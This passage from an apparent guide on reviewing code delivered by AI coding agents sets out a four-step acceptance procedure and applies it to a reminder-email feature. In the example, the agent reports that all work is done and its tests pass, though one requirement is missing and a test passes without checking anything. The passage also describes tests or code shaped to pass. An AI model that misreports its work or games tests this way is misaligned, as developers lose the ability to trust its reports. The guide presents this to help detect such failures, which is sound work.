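| Group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Safety document | 15.2 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points |

The lead alone gave uneven results across models, and the combination was the most reliable. Catching more cases also meant treating more patients and spending more. The study covered only Claude models and tasks with conflicting goals, so it doesn't show that a safety lead would find ordinary bugs. But if several agents build the export, it makes sense to put one in charge of who can see customers' data, and have it test the finished page instead of one file.

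### An acceptance procedure

The checks can go in this order:

| Step | Failure | Cheapest check | Bad result | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed requirements | A fresh agent lists the code and test for each requirement | An empty cell, or cited code that does something else | Trying the untested requirements, and deciding whether each requirement was right |
| 2 | Tests or code shaped to pass | A script lists deleted or weakened tests, runs the held-out tests, then breaks the cited code and reruns each test | A held-out test fails, or a visible test passes on broken code | Comparing each test's expected result with the requirement |
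| 3 | Duplicated code | A fresh agent names the closest existing function for each new piece of logic | An existing function does the same job, but the new code doesn't call it | Deciding whether the two must always agree |
| 4 | Needless transformations | Print one awkward value after each step | The value changes form and changes back, and nothing used the form in between | Confirming that the extra steps have no purpose |

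The matrix comes first because the developer uses it in step 2 to find the code to break. Duplicates come before transformations because replacing a copy with a call to the existing function often removes the conversions around the copy. After the agent makes repairs, the developer should repeat all four steps, since the repairs are new code.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, although earlier sections give evidence for several of its checks. It doesn't replace a security review, because an attacker's hidden addition wouldn't appear in a list of requirements. To look for such additions, the developer can at least have a script list every changed file that isn't in the matrix.

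### One delivery with all four failures

Suppose the invoice firm now wants reminder emails. The developer writes four requirements:

1. Email a reminder for each unpaid invoice that is more than 30 days late.
2. Show the amount as it appears on the invoice page.
3. Send nothing for an invoice that the customer has disputed.
4. Send at most one reminder per invoice in any 14 days.

The agent reports that everything is finished and all three of its tests pass. This is its code, with the test for requirement 3:

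```python
def send_reminders(invoices, today):
    for inv in invoices:
        due = date.fromisoformat(inv.due.isoformat())
        if inv.status == "unpaid" and (today - due).days > 30:
            euros, rest = divmod(inv.cents, 100)
            send_email(inv.customer, f"Please pay €{euros}.{rest:02d}.")

def test_no_reminder_for_disputed_invoice():
    inv = Invoice("Acme", 12000, due=date(2026, 12, 1),
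                  status="unpaid", disputed=True)
    with patch("app.send_email") as email:
        send_reminders([inv], today=date(2026, 12, 5))
    email.assert_not_called()
```

For steps 1 and 2, a separate agent fills in the first three columns of the matrix, and a script fills in the last:

| Requirement | Code | Test | Does the test fail when the code is broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Late, unpaid invoices | The `if` line | `test_late_invoice` | Yes |
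| 2. Amount as on the page | The `divmod` line | `test_amount` | Yes |
| 3. Nothing if disputed | `inv.status == "unpaid"` | `test_no_reminder_for_disputed_invoice` | No |
| 4. One per 14 days | None found | None | No test to run |

**Step 1.** No code implements requirement 4, so if the program runs every morning, a customer with a late invoice will get a reminder every day.

**Step 2.** The test for requirement 3 still passes when the script removes the status check. The developer sees that the test's invoice is only four days late, so the program wouldn't send a reminder even if the customer hadn't disputed it. She changes the due date to 1 October, and the test fails on the agent's original code because the application stores disputes in a separate field, `disputed`, which that code never reads.

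**Step 3.** The separate agent identifies `format_amount` as the existing function closest to the `divmod` line. Both give the same amounts for ordinary invoices, but the `divmod` line gets refunds wrong, as the copy in the export did. Requirement 2 is that the amounts must match the page, so the developer has the agent replace that line with a call to `format_amount`.

**Step 4.** She has the program print the due date after each step. The program converts the date to the text "2026-12-01" and then back to a date. Nothing uses the text, so `inv.due` alone is enough.

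She could have found most of this faster by reading the code, which is only six lines long. The procedure saves time when there are 600 lines, because she still reads only the matrix, the expected results and the few places where a check went wrong. Neither method would reveal that the firm has promised its largest customer 60 days to pay, so somebody who knows about that promise has to read the requirements.

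### How much to check

The right amount of checking depends mainly on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. OpenAI's team can accept code quickly because it can also correct it quickly, but a correction can't undo a leak of customer data. Defra, the UK government's environment department, considers human review of AI-generated code essential and requires a second reviewer where security depends on the code. OWASP wants people to write the tests for permissions and other security features themselves. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% of developers said they used a change's risk or importance to decide how closely to review it.

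A firm could divide its work roughly like this:

| If the code is wrong | Example | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| A few employees notice, and someone fixes it the same day | The layout of an internal report | Agents and scripts run all four steps, and a person tries the feature once |
| It costs money or annoys customers, but the firm can put it right | Reminder emails | A person also reads the matrix and every expected result, and the firm sends the first reminders to its own staff |
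| Nobody can undo it, or it exposes private data | Permissions, payments, deleting records | A person writes the tests and reads every line involved, and a second person reviews it |

Estimates of the harm an error could do should also account for how long it could stay hidden. A broken page layout is obvious on the first day, but a missing audit entry might not matter until an investigation two years later, when nobody can recreate it. The audit log therefore belongs closer to the bottom row than you would expect from its few lines of code.

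One delivery can contain work from every row. In the export, the developer should read the permission check line by line, together with any other code that can send invoices to a browser. She can rely on the tests to check the column headings.
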